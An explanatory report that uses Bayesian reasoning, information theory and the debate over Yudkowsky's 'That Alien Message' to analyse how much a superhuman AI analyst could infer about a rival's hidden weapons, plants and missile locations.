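# What superhuman AI analysts could and could not infer about an adversary's hidden military capabilities

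## Evidence, uncertainty and the analyst's problem

States conceal the designs of their weapons, the number and location of their missiles and submarines, and sometimes whole programs. Intelligence analysts try to infer these things from what a rival fails to conceal, and may use satellite photographs, intercepted signals, trade records, scientific papers and agents' reports. If one state had AI analysts far better than any human, which secrets could a rival still keep?

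AI companies and scholars of international relations have both begun to ask what AI could infer about hidden military capabilities. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, lists as one of the main technical uncertainties whether AI will infer protected information from unprotected information. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear state deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, and many of those would survive only because the enemy cannot find them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that an AI far beyond human ability could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also reports the reply of the political scientist James Fearon, who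 expects countermeasures that even such an AI would struggle to overcome. For states that try to build a bomb in secret, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes an arms race between detection and concealment, and leaves open whether detection can keep pace.

There are two common views of how much a superhuman AI analyst could infer about an adversary's hidden military capabilities. One is that no reasoner, however clever, can infer a fact that has left no trace in the available evidence, so good security still works. The other is that human analysts draw so little from the evidence they already have that a much better reasoner would learn a great deal from it. These views conflict less than they seem to, but showing where they do conflict takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

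### What there is to find out

In this report, the hidden fact is what the analyst wants to know, modeled as a quantity with several possible values, one of them true. The evidence is everything the analyst can observe that might depend on the hidden fact. The hider is the side that conceals a capability, and the finder is the side that tries to discover it.

An analyst trying to learn how a hidden weapon works can reason from physics, which an adversary cannot conceal. Pruet and colleagues call knowledge of how a weapon works a "technological secret" and say that a smart enough person, or a good enough AI, can in principle rediscover it. Their example is public key cryptography, which lets two parties exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered the method and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. An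 analyst might find a workable weapon design without stealing anything, but would still not know which design the adversary chose.

A rival government chooses how many weapons to have and where to keep them. Laws of nature don't determine these choices, so an analyst has to observe some of their effects. Information about locations also goes out of date. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick warned that evidence about a government's current policy has a limited life-span because the policy changes. This applies even more to photographs of mobile launchers, which can move after the picture is taken.

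Military planners would also need to know where nearly all of a rival's weapons are. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, notes that a disarming attack would have to find and destroy the rival's silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines all at once. Suppose an analyst is 95 per cent sure of the position of each of twelve submarines, the number of Columbia-class boats the United States plans to build. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve positions are right is only 54 per cent.

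The remaining kind of question is whether a secret program exists at all. An unsuccessful search may mean either that the program does not exist or that it is well hidden.

Better analysis can improve a forecast of a decision that a rival has not yet made, but it cannot uncover the decision, because there is none yet. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent illustrated the distinction with a briefing on a newly photographed airfield. The photographs showed that the airfield existed and that its longest runway measured 10,000 feet. It was almost certainly a military airfield, and that question had an answer even though the briefer did not have it. Whether the country would lengthen the runways was perhaps something "no man alive can know", since its leaders might not have decided. Once leaders have made a decision in private, there is a fact to infer, and Pruet and colleagues suggest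 that in an extreme limit AI might come close to reconstructing a cabinet's deliberations without a spy or a leak.

Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, draws a similar distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*. Puzzles have answers, and the number, range and accuracy of Soviet missiles were puzzles. The answer to a mystery depends on how events and many other factors interact in the future. Treverton suggests that analysts might have done better on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction by treating them as a mystery, because they might then have asked whether Saddam Hussein was boasting of weapons he lacked to frighten his neighbours. That is a good question, but it does not make the weapons a mystery in his sense, because Iraq either had them or did not when the analysts were writing. Saddam's fear of his neighbours matters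 because it offers another explanation for the same evidence.

### One plant, eight sites

Suppose a finder knows that a rival has built one secret plant at one of eight sites, and has no reason to favour any of them. The finder's prior, meaning the probability given to each site before looking at the evidence, is therefore one in eight. A sensor can examine one site at a time. It reports "yes" in 80 per cent of readings at the plant and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of readings at an empty site. The finder points it at site A and gets a "yes". How probable is it that the plant is at A?

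After a "yes" at A, the probability that the plant is there is 36 per cent, not the 80 per cent one might expect. The likelihood of a piece of evidence is the probability that it would appear if a given possibility were true. A correct "yes" at A has probability 1/8 × 0.8, or 0.1, and a mistaken one has probability 7/8 × 0.2, or 0.175. Bayes' rule divides the first figure by the sum of the two, 0.1/0.275, which gives 36 per cent. This is the posterior, the probability after the finder has taken the evidence into account. The plant is probably at one of the other seven sites, although A is now four times as likely as any one of them.

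The same rule is easier to use with odds. In a CIA test program that Zlotnick described, analysts used the equation R = P × L. P is the prior odds between two hypotheses, R is the revised odds, and L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The analysts judged only L, and a machine stored the running odds and did the multiplication. For site A, the prior odds are 1 to 7 and a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the revised odds are 4 to 7. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so the revised odds are 1 to 28.

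Information theory measures how much the finder has learned in bits. Shannon developed the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study the transmission of messages. A bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so finding the right site among eight takes three bits (eight to four, four to two, two to one). When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average number of bits still needed is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each.

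| | Before the reading | After "yes" at A | After "no" at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of site A | 12.5% | 36.4% | 3.4% |
| Probability of each other site | 12.5% | 9.1% | 13.8% |
| Entropy | 3.00 bits | 2.73 bits | 2.93 bits |

The reading at A will be "yes" 27.5 per cent of the time and "no" 72.5 per cent, so the finder should expect an entropy of about 2.87 bits after one reading. The expected drop in entropy, about 0.13 bits, is the mutual information between the reading and the location of the plant. That is very little for a sensor that sounds fairly reliable. Even one reading at each of the eight sites, with independent errors, yields only about one bit on average, which leaves the finder roughly as uncertain as if four sites were still equally likely. Real evidence also seldom settles a case, as Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, and usually just makes one hypothesis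 or another more or less likely.

Mutual information is an average, so a particular reading can leave the analyst less certain than before. Suppose an analyst is initially 80 per cent sure of site A and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven sites. A "no" reading lowers the probability of A to 50 per cent and raises the entropy from 1.28 to 2.40 bits. The reading is still useful, because the analyst's initial confidence may have been misplaced.

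Some evidence doesn't change the odds at all. If the rival fences all eight sites regardless of where the plant is, a photograph of a fence at A is equally likely under every possibility. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior equals the prior. Other evidence has almost as little effect, for less obvious reasons. Zlotnick considered a large power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By that stage, warnings and alerts have already ruled out a relaxed policy, so the remaining alternative to invasion is severe pressure just short of it. Troop movements are almost as likely under that alternative as under invasion, so they barely change the odds.

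Repeating the reading can fail to help for a related reason. Three independent "yes" readings at A would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 and raise the probability that the plant is there to 90 per cent. But if the false alarms come from ordinary factories that give off the same heat as the plant, such a factory will set off the sensor every time. Further "yes" readings then add no information after the first, and the probability stays at 36 per cent.

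The answer also depends on the finder's prior. One "yes" raises the probability for a site from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Richards Heuer's handbook for CIA analysts gives a military example in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. A pilot who identifies fighters correctly 80 per cent of the time reports that a Cambodian jet attacked his mission, in an area where 85 per cent of the fighters are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. The probability that the jet was Cambodian is 41 per cent, but people commonly answer 80 per cent because they ignore the prior.

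No evidence can raise a prior of zero. If the plant is at a ninth site that the finder never listed, Bayes' rule will keep dividing the probability among the eight wrong sites. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer therefore begins by having a group of analysts list the possibilities, and he cautions that people are rather poor at thinking of them all.

Evidence about a plant's location is only weak evidence that a plant exists. If the finder had started with even odds that the rival had built one, the "yes" at A would raise that probability only from 50 to 58 per cent, because the "yes" is just 1.375 times as likely if a plant exists as if none does (0.275 against 0.2).

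### Absent, too hard to extract, or missed

The argument between the two views predates modern AI. Zlotnick reported that the "intelligence pragmatist" wanted more evidence that needed almost no interpretation, and thought it would help more than any formal logic. The Bayesian replied that analysts must do the best they can with the evidence they have. The finder can be ignorant for three different reasons, and which view is right depends on the reason.

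The evidence may not contain the information an analyst needs. For example, a hider may give every site the same fence, heat and guard post, so that the mutual information between the evidence and the location of what is hidden is zero. A better analyst cannot help in that case, because no processing of the evidence can increase this mutual information (the data processing inequality), and only a new observation can. Usually only some of the information is missing, and the evidence may contain one of the three bits needed to find the location.

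The information may instead be present but too hard to extract. Suppose the finder intercepts an encrypted message that names the site, and only one key turns it into sensible text. Mathematically, the finder now has all three bits, but may have no usable information, meaning information that a reasoner with limited computing power can extract, because trying the keys would take more computing than anyone has. The amount of usable information can change while the evidence stays the same. Pruet and colleagues quote the US standards agency NIST on "harvest now, decrypt later", the practice of storing encrypted data in the hope that a future quantum computer will decrypt it. They add that AI may make advances in mathematics and algorithms that weaken encryption, including the newer kinds designed to resist quantum computers.

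People may also miss information that is available to them. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) summarises decades of psychological research in which people broke the rules of probability, failed to notice missing information and trusted their own judgments too much. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes how such overconfidence can affect estimates of missile or tank production. An analyst may give a range and call it 75 per cent likely to contain the true figure, but in experiments the true figure falls outside such ranges far more than a quarter of the time. Organisations also miss information. Treverton recalls in Smithsonian magazine that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored amid a mass of other threat reports. In Zlotnick's account, an analyst in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees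 who said they had seen missiles because he already doubted that Moscow would be foolish enough to send them.

Hindsight makes this last case look more common than it is, because once the outcome is known, a report consistent with it seems to have been strong evidence all along. A fair test uses the likelihood ratio at the time, which was close to 1 for the report of troops on the border, so an analyst who failed to predict the invasion from that report alone had not overlooked anything in it.

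## The view that no intellect can recover what the evidence lacks

When a hider makes every site look the same, even a better analyst cannot find the right one. The strongest case for lasting secrets extends this point to partial evidence. It uses theorems that assume nothing about how an analyst reasons, so they also apply to machines not yet built. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call such results "algorithm-independent".

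### Why processing adds nothing

Call the hidden fact X, the evidence E and the analyst's conclusion C. The data processing inequality is

I(X; C) ≤ I(X; E),

where I stands for mutual information. In words, the conclusion cannot have more bits in common with the hidden fact than the evidence has.

The proof works by counting the information about X in E and C together, in two different orders. Someone who reads the evidence first gets I(X; E) from it. The conclusion then adds nothing, because the analyst worked it out from the evidence, perhaps with some guesswork that has no connection to X. The total is therefore I(X; E). Someone who reads the conclusion first gets I(X; C) from it, and reading the evidence afterward cannot reduce that amount. The total is the same in either order, so I(X; C) cannot be larger than I(X; E).

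In the earlier example of a plant at one of eight sites, a single sensor reading carried about 0.13 bits of information on the location. A memo based on that reading alone can carry no more than this, whoever writes it, and a poor memo carries less.

The theorem holds only when E includes everything through which the hidden fact could have influenced the conclusion, including the analyst's background knowledge where it depends on that fact. A superhuman analyst would have far more of this knowledge than a human, and might have read every engineering paper that the rival's institutes ever published. If those papers depend in any way on where the plant is, they belong in E. This requirement makes the theorem very general, but it also means that an analyst can have much more evidence than anyone has thought to list.

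An analyst also cannot escape the limit by choosing each observation based on earlier ones. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for this case and show that, if the errors are independent, the total information is at most the sum of what each observation can carry. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time can supply at most 0.28 bits per reading, even if the analyst asks the best possible question. Obtaining the three bits needed in the eight-site example would therefore take at least about eleven readings.

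### Degraded evidence

Mutual information measures uncertainty, but a military planner cares about making good decisions. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about how useful evidence is for decisions. One source of evidence is a garbled version of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise, without knowing the hidden fact, as with a blurred copy of a sharp photograph. Blackwell showed that a garbled version is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision-maker's goals and prior beliefs.

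*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives the simple half of the argument. A finder with the sharp photograph can always blur it and act as they would have with the blurred one, so the sharp photograph must be at least as good. The converse is much harder to prove. It states that if every decision-maker does at least as well with one source as with another, the second must be a garbled version of the first.

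Software that sharpens a blurred picture of a launcher fills in the missing detail from what it has learned about other launchers. If the launcher is a typical one, the result may be accurate. But if the rival has modified it in a way that the blur hides completely, the software cannot show the modification.

Many pairs of sources have no such ranking, because neither is a garbled version of the other. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) therefore calls Blackwell's ranking a partial order. In such a pair, the source with more bits may be the less useful one. Rauh and colleagues construct an example, which can be applied to a group of launchers whose position is hidden. The launchers are in their garrison with probability 3/8, in a northern forest with probability 3/8 or in a southern forest with probability 1/4. The finder can search one forest, and gains only if the launchers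 are there.

| | First report | Second report | Mutual information | Chance of searching the right forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Garrison 50%, north 50% | Garrison 25%, north 25%, south 50% | 0.31 bits | 50% |
| Source 2 | Garrison 75%, north 25% | North 50%, south 50% | 0.66 bits | 37.5% |

Each source gives its two reports equally often, and the percentages are the finder's posterior after each report. Source 2 carries twice as much information, but much of it is about whether the launchers are in the garrison, and knowing that doesn't help the finder. A hider might therefore tolerate a leak of many bits if those bits don't help an attacker.

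*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states Blackwell's theorem for single-player decision problems, in which nobody reacts to what the decision-maker can see. That limit matters between adversaries, because a rival that learns of a sharper satellite may start moving its launchers under cover, and the side looking for them may end up with worse evidence than before.

### One missile in 32 shelters

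How often must an analyst be wrong? Suppose a rival has hidden one missile in one of 32 shelters, and the finder has no reason to favour any of them. Finding the right one takes five bits. Suppose also that all the finder's evidence together carries two bits on average. Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, then gives a minimum rate of error:

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M = 1 − (2 + 1) / 5 = 40 per cent.

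Here M is the number of equally likely possibilities and I is the mutual information between the evidence and the location.

By the data processing inequality, at least three of the five bits are still missing on average after the analyst has named a shelter. The answers to two questions would supply them. The first question is whether the analyst is right, and its answer carries at most one bit. The second arises only if the analyst is wrong. It is which of the other 31 shelters holds the missile, and its answer carries slightly less than five bits. On average, then, the two answers carry at most one bit plus five bits times the error rate. That total must be at least three bits, so the error rate must be at least two fifths. Without rounding, the minimum is 41 per cent. It falls to 24 per cent if the evidence carries three bits, and to 10 per cent if it carries four.

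These figures are for the most favourable kind of evidence. Other evidence with the same two bits can leave even a perfect analyst wrong far more often:

| Evidence, each kind carrying two bits on average | How often a perfect analyst names the wrong shelter |
|---|---|
| An informant who always names a shelter, is right 59% of the time and otherwise names a wrong one at random | 41% |
| Intercepted messages that reveal the exact shelter on 40% of days and nothing on the others | 58% |
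| Photographs that always rule out 24 of the 32 shelters | 88% |

The intercepts may worry the hider more than the informant does, although they leave the finder wrong more often. On 40 per cent of days the finder knows with certainty where the missile is, and an attacker who can choose the day could wait for one of these. Adding missiles reduces the hider's risk only if the leaks are independent. With ten missiles, each in its own set of 32 shelters, independent leaks would expose all ten on about one day in ten thousand. If a single broken code exposes them all together, all ten are exposed on 40 per cent of days.

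An attacker may not need to find the exact shelter either. Scarlett and Cevher give a form of Fano's inequality for answers that only have to be close. If one warhead can destroy a group of four neighbouring shelters, the attacker only has to identify one group out of eight, and the minimum error rate with two bits of evidence drops from 41 to 14 per cent. A hider who relies on uncertainty about location needs enough of it to survive the weapons an attacker would use, which may require spacing the shelters far apart as well as building many of them.

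### Missing data, false data and the future

Few people who doubt the power of AI analysts cite these theorems, but several of their arguments have the same basis. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency who later headed US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) that governments often cannot get adequate data to avoid surprise. The obstacles he lists are the difficulty of collection, corrupted data, legal limits, classification barriers and spoofing by adversaries' AI systems. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he adds that AI systems may have plenty of data they don't need and still lack the data they do. He cites North Korea as a target on which collection remains difficult. He also thinks AI is worsening the problem of false information, because it can produce disinformation and deepfakes on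 a massive scale.

Most of these obstacles apply directly to hidden facts. Collection gaps leave information out of the evidence, and corruption damages what was collected. Spoofing can be worse than a gap, because an analyst who mistakes false data for real data may become confident in the wrong answer. Legal limits and classification barriers differ because the missing information may already be inside the finder's own government. A rival cannot rely on these restrictions, since the finder's government could lift them without collecting anything new.

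Some of Brenner's historical examples better support the opposite view. He recalls that in 1973 Israel's chief of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, "despite ample evidence" that it intended to. In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. A better analyst might have used the evidence in the first case and considered the possibility in the second. Brenner expects that a humanlike machine would have its own biases and could be surprised too. That may be true of some machines, but it is a prediction about their flaws and doesn't follow from any limit on the evidence.

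His remaining arguments are about predicting the future. He argues that a system in a given state can develop in several ways, that small errors of observation spoil long-range forecasts, and that governments react to one another. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, he says, but a government may change its plans when it sees a rival prepare. These are good reasons to expect that AI will not eliminate strategic surprise, but they have little bearing on whether AI could find a missile that is already in its shelter. The missile's location is settled, so finding it depends only on what traces it has left.

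Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a great deal from AI, but he also counts the need for data among the limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he compares adding intelligence without removing such limits to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

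This exception is important because an AI could help to collect new evidence. Amodei rejects the common view that AI can only analyse the data biologists give it ("Garbage in, garbage out"). He imagines AI as a biologist that designs experiments, directs people and laboratory robots, and invents new methods of measurement. He concludes that a lack of data limits intelligence most in the short run, and that over time intelligence makes it possible to work around it. By analogy, an AI that helps to design sensors and decide where to point them could obtain evidence that its human predecessors never had. The data processing inequality would still hold, but it would apply to a larger body of evidence. The analogy is imperfect because an adversary, unlike a cell, may deliberately interfere with the measurements.

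Amodei also names "intrinsic complexity" as a limit on prediction. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little. The research group AI Impacts has made the fullest version of this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which considers a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that is still subject to the laws of physics. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the same place. No measurement can be perfectly precise, and by then the uncertainty in the initial ones has grown too large.

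Heninger (2023) analyses a pinball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and standing at least 5 centimetres apart. Because the disks are curved, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, more than the radius of a disk. No intelligence can predict the path beyond that point, because quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's starting state more precisely. Each bounce removes about 2.3 bits of information about the ball's position, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

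This argument applies to hidden facts only when the finder's evidence is old. A submarine's current position is a hidden fact, but a finder who last saw it ten days ago has to forecast where it went. If it can travel the same distance each day in any direction, the area where it might be is a hundred times larger after ten days than after one. That adds 6.6 bits of uncertainty, which comes from the crew's freedom to choose a course and doesn't depend on chaos. A new sighting would remove the uncertainty about where the submarine is today, but nothing can remove it from a forecast of next month's position.

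Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when nobody can predict what the system will do next. They add that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. An analyst who cannot tell which shelter a crew will choose next month might still learn how often crews choose each one.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that the essay merges two different claims, since an AI could fall far short of omniscience and still be far better than people. Heninger and Johnson do not deny this, and accept that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human ability. The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people make successful plans all the time in the same chaotic world, so the argument proves too much if it is meant to show that a superintelligence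 could achieve little. It argues that the key question is how much predictable structure people have left unused.

### What the theorems leave open

The same question arises for hidden facts. The theorems limit what an analyst can conclude from a given body of evidence and a given prior. Anyone applying them has to supply both, and either may be more favourable to the analyst than it seems.

The figure of five bits for 32 shelters assumed that the finder had no prior reason to favour any of them. If crews use eight convenient shelters near the road 90 per cent of the time, an analyst who has learned this habit starts with only 3.6 bits of uncertainty. If the day's evidence still carries two bits, the minimum error rate falls from 41 to 19 per cent. The analyst must have learned the habit from earlier evidence, perhaps years of old photographs, and the data processing inequality still holds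 once that evidence is counted. But a hider who calculated the risk from the day's evidence alone would have greatly underestimated it. The best defence is to choose shelters at random, so that there is no habit to learn.

The amount of information in the evidence is even harder to establish. A hider who examines each document or signal separately, and suppresses those that reveal something, can still miss information that appears only when they are combined. Adding up the separate amounts gives a safe upper limit only if, as Scarlett and Cevher state, the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the hidden fact is given. Suppose one leaked document gives the shelter number after a clerk has added a secret random number to it, starting again from 1 after 32, and another gives the random number. Together the documents carry all five bits of information about the shelter, though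 neither carries any alone. Real documents rarely fit together so neatly, but an analyst that can compare millions of them is more likely to find pairs that work in a similar way, and a censor who checks them one at a time will pass both.

Analysts' failures also do not show how much information the evidence contains. Suppose human analysts name the right shelter 10 per cent of the time, about three times as often as chance. Fano's inequality implies that their evidence carries at least 0.07 bits, but it could carry all five bits needed to identify the shelter. The human record therefore cannot show that a better analyst would fail as well. Showing that would require knowing how the evidence is produced. This is known for a message encrypted under what Shannon called perfect secrecy, where the intercepted text is independent of the message's content.

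Success is much more informative than failure about how much information the evidence contains. If an AI system named the right shelter in 80 per cent of a long series of fair trials, its evidence would have to contain at least 3.3 bits on average, no matter how often people had failed with the same evidence.

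## The view that human analysts leave most of the evidence unused

Human analysts can have all the evidence they need to answer a question and still fail to answer it for decades. People who expect a great deal from AI analysts think this is common. They accept that the evidence limits what anyone can infer, but argue that human analysts fall so far short of that limit that a much better reasoner could learn far more from the same evidence.

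### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the best-known version of this argument in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story's world the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, with one star each second becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes encode a message of about 4.2 million bits, roughly the size of a small digital photograph, which takes a month and a half to arrive.

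Scientists soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the pattern almost repeats after 512 groups, as the rows of a picture would. After years of work, many of them believe that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat grid. A second grid arrives ten years later and shows that some objects have moved. After the third, the scientists have to make a major change to their theory of how the objects move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow and rather unintelligent beings who seem to be running the scientists' universe on a computer. Humanity eventually outwits them, in what feels to the senders like three days. In the story, the humans represent an AI and the senders represent us.

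Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near "making efficient use of sensory data". He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He also states the limit on such inferences, which is that one more bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose a missile is equally likely to be in any of 32 shelters. Learning whether it is in the first sixteen always rules out half of them. Learning whether it is in shelter 7 rules out 31 shelters if the answer is yes, but that happens only once in 32 times, so on average it rules out just 6 per cent of the probability. Yudkowsky adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He therefore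 accepts the data processing inequality, at least in substance. He complains that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be close to what they can already do. His counterexample is a supernova, whose power is limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

The limit offers little reassurance to anyone hiding a weapon, because specifying its location takes few bits. A mobile launcher somewhere in a million square kilometres could be in any of 100 million squares 100 metres across. Picking out the right square takes 27 bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store a four-letter word. A single satellite photograph contains many millions of bits, more than enough to specify the launcher's location. But if the launcher was under a roof that looks like every other roof, the photograph may contain no information about which roof it was. Yudkowsky's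 argument removes one reason for confidence in secrecy, but it does not show that there is much evidence about any particular secret.

### The ideal predictor and why nobody can build it

Yudkowsky compares human performance with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the method rests on Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and on Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations.

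The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor then discards every program whose output disagrees with the data so far, and lets the rest vote on what comes next. If x is the data so far, the total weight of the surviving programs is

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

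where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs predicting a 1.

A program ten bits shorter than its rival starts with about a thousand times the weight, so the evidence has to favour the rival by more than that factor to overturn the ranking. This preference for short programs is why the method learns quickly in a simple world. If a program of L bits generated the data, it is among the programs being weighted, with a weight of at least 2^−L. The data never rule it out, so M(x) never falls below 2^−L. However long the predictor runs, it therefore loses at most L bits in total compared with someone who knew the true program from the start. If the laws behind the data fit into a thousand bits, its total surprise is at most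 a thousand bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the method as a gold standard for learning that no computer can carry out. To add up the weights exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever without printing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) traces the difficulty to this result.

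A computer can still approximate the answer by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The running total for M(x) can only rise toward its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can move away from its true value when one total rises faster than the other. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that the approximation reaches the right answer in the limit but need not get closer at each step. Anyone who stops the computation early has no general way to know how far off the prediction is.

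Today's language models can be far from the ideal even on simple sequences. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested how well 26 models predicted each next digit in a stream generated by a small program. It compared them with a simple formula that uses only how often each digit has already appeared. By the same reasoning as before, a predictor that gives this formula a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was already 4.5 bits behind the formula, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

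These models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Zenil and colleagues consider frontier systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates, though still limited ones, because they also construct explicit models such as programs. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's belief that reasoners could be much better than existing ones. It is also a reason not to treat Solomonoff induction as a forecast of what any real AI will infer.

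Even the ideal predictor would have no advantage in inferring some hidden facts. Yudkowsky's example works because, as he says, the laws of physics are short, so a preference for short programs leads toward them. But if a rival hides a missile in one of 32 shelters chosen at random, a program that puts it in shelter 7 is about as long as one that puts it in shelter 20. The predictor therefore starts with close to five bits of uncertainty, like everyone else.

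### What a few frames cannot distinguish

In 2023 the blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, published a reply to the claim about the apple. titotal accepts that an AI might work out from two or three frames that it is looking at solid three-dimensional objects that can move and accelerate, but argues that each further frame adds less because it mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed. titotal adds that high resolution doesn't guarantee more information, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is hardly more informative than a toy one.

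Newton's theory already goes well beyond what the webcam can show. It says that all masses attract one another, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move closer together. In ten seconds, the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each by only about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. To measure the attraction between two objects in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, a very heavy ball and an enclosure that kept out every draught, and titotal notes that nobody could perform that experiment by accident.

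Several simpler theories also fit the frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have an unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating upward. Newton's explanation requires a mass outside the picture about 10²⁵ times larger than anything in it, and titotal argues that Occam's razor would count against it. A steadily accelerating spaceship and a planet's gravity would make the apple fall in the same way, so the two explanations are indistinguishable on this evidence. More intelligence would not help to choose between them, but new evidence, such as a view out of the spaceship's window, might.

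Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it with a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which took centuries of observations to establish, and with the slight bending of starlight near the sun, seen during an eclipse. A video of an apple would show neither effect. Near the end of the post, titotal admits that the pictures of an apple and of grass shown to readers were computer graphics, made by software that used neither theory of gravity.

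Some readers gave good answers. One argued that titotal had confused a theory that is simple to state with one that is easy to simulate. Einstein's equations are hard to solve on a computer, but they are short for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, so an ideal reasoner might not rank them far below Newton's. In reply, titotal conceded that general relativity could count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for a mind that had seen only three pictures. Another reader noted that a full hypothesis must also describe the camera, the planet and the way a scene becomes pixels. That description may be much longer than the laws, and the ideal predictor might accept more complicated laws in exchange for a simpler account of the camera. Others thought titotal had ignored most of what the pictures show. Shadows, reflections in water drops and differences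 between the colour channels depend on how light behaves, and may hold more information about physics than the fall does.

Much of the dispute comes from two readings of Yudkowsky's sentence. In titotal's reading, a superintelligence has "deduced" a theory only if it gives the theory a substantial probability and can use it. Yudkowsky wrote only that the theory would be one of the hypotheses under consideration. The claim is very probably false on titotal's reading, because the frames lack the information needed to distinguish the theories. It may well be true on the weaker reading, which still matters for intelligence work. A machine that considers thousands of hypotheses is less likely than a person to leave the ninth site off its list, but it would still need evidence from that site to conclude that the plant was there.

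No real AI analyst would start with only three frames and no background knowledge, as titotal acknowledges. It would also have textbooks, maps and decades of reporting. But however much the analyst already knows, its observations must still bear on the question. To reveal a hidden weapons plant, they must capture something that differs depending on whether the plant is there. The difference must be large enough for the available instruments to detect, and it must not be obscured by variation from ordinary causes.

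### The decoding contest

A contest in 2022 tested a small part of Yudkowsky's story. A user of the forum LessWrong posted a file of unexplained binary data, pretending that a friend at NASA had sent it, and gave readers two weeks to work out together what process had produced it. The announcement, *contest an alien message*, acknowledges that the task in the story might be easy for Solomonoff induction and asks whether reasoners with limited computing power have any chance of succeeding.

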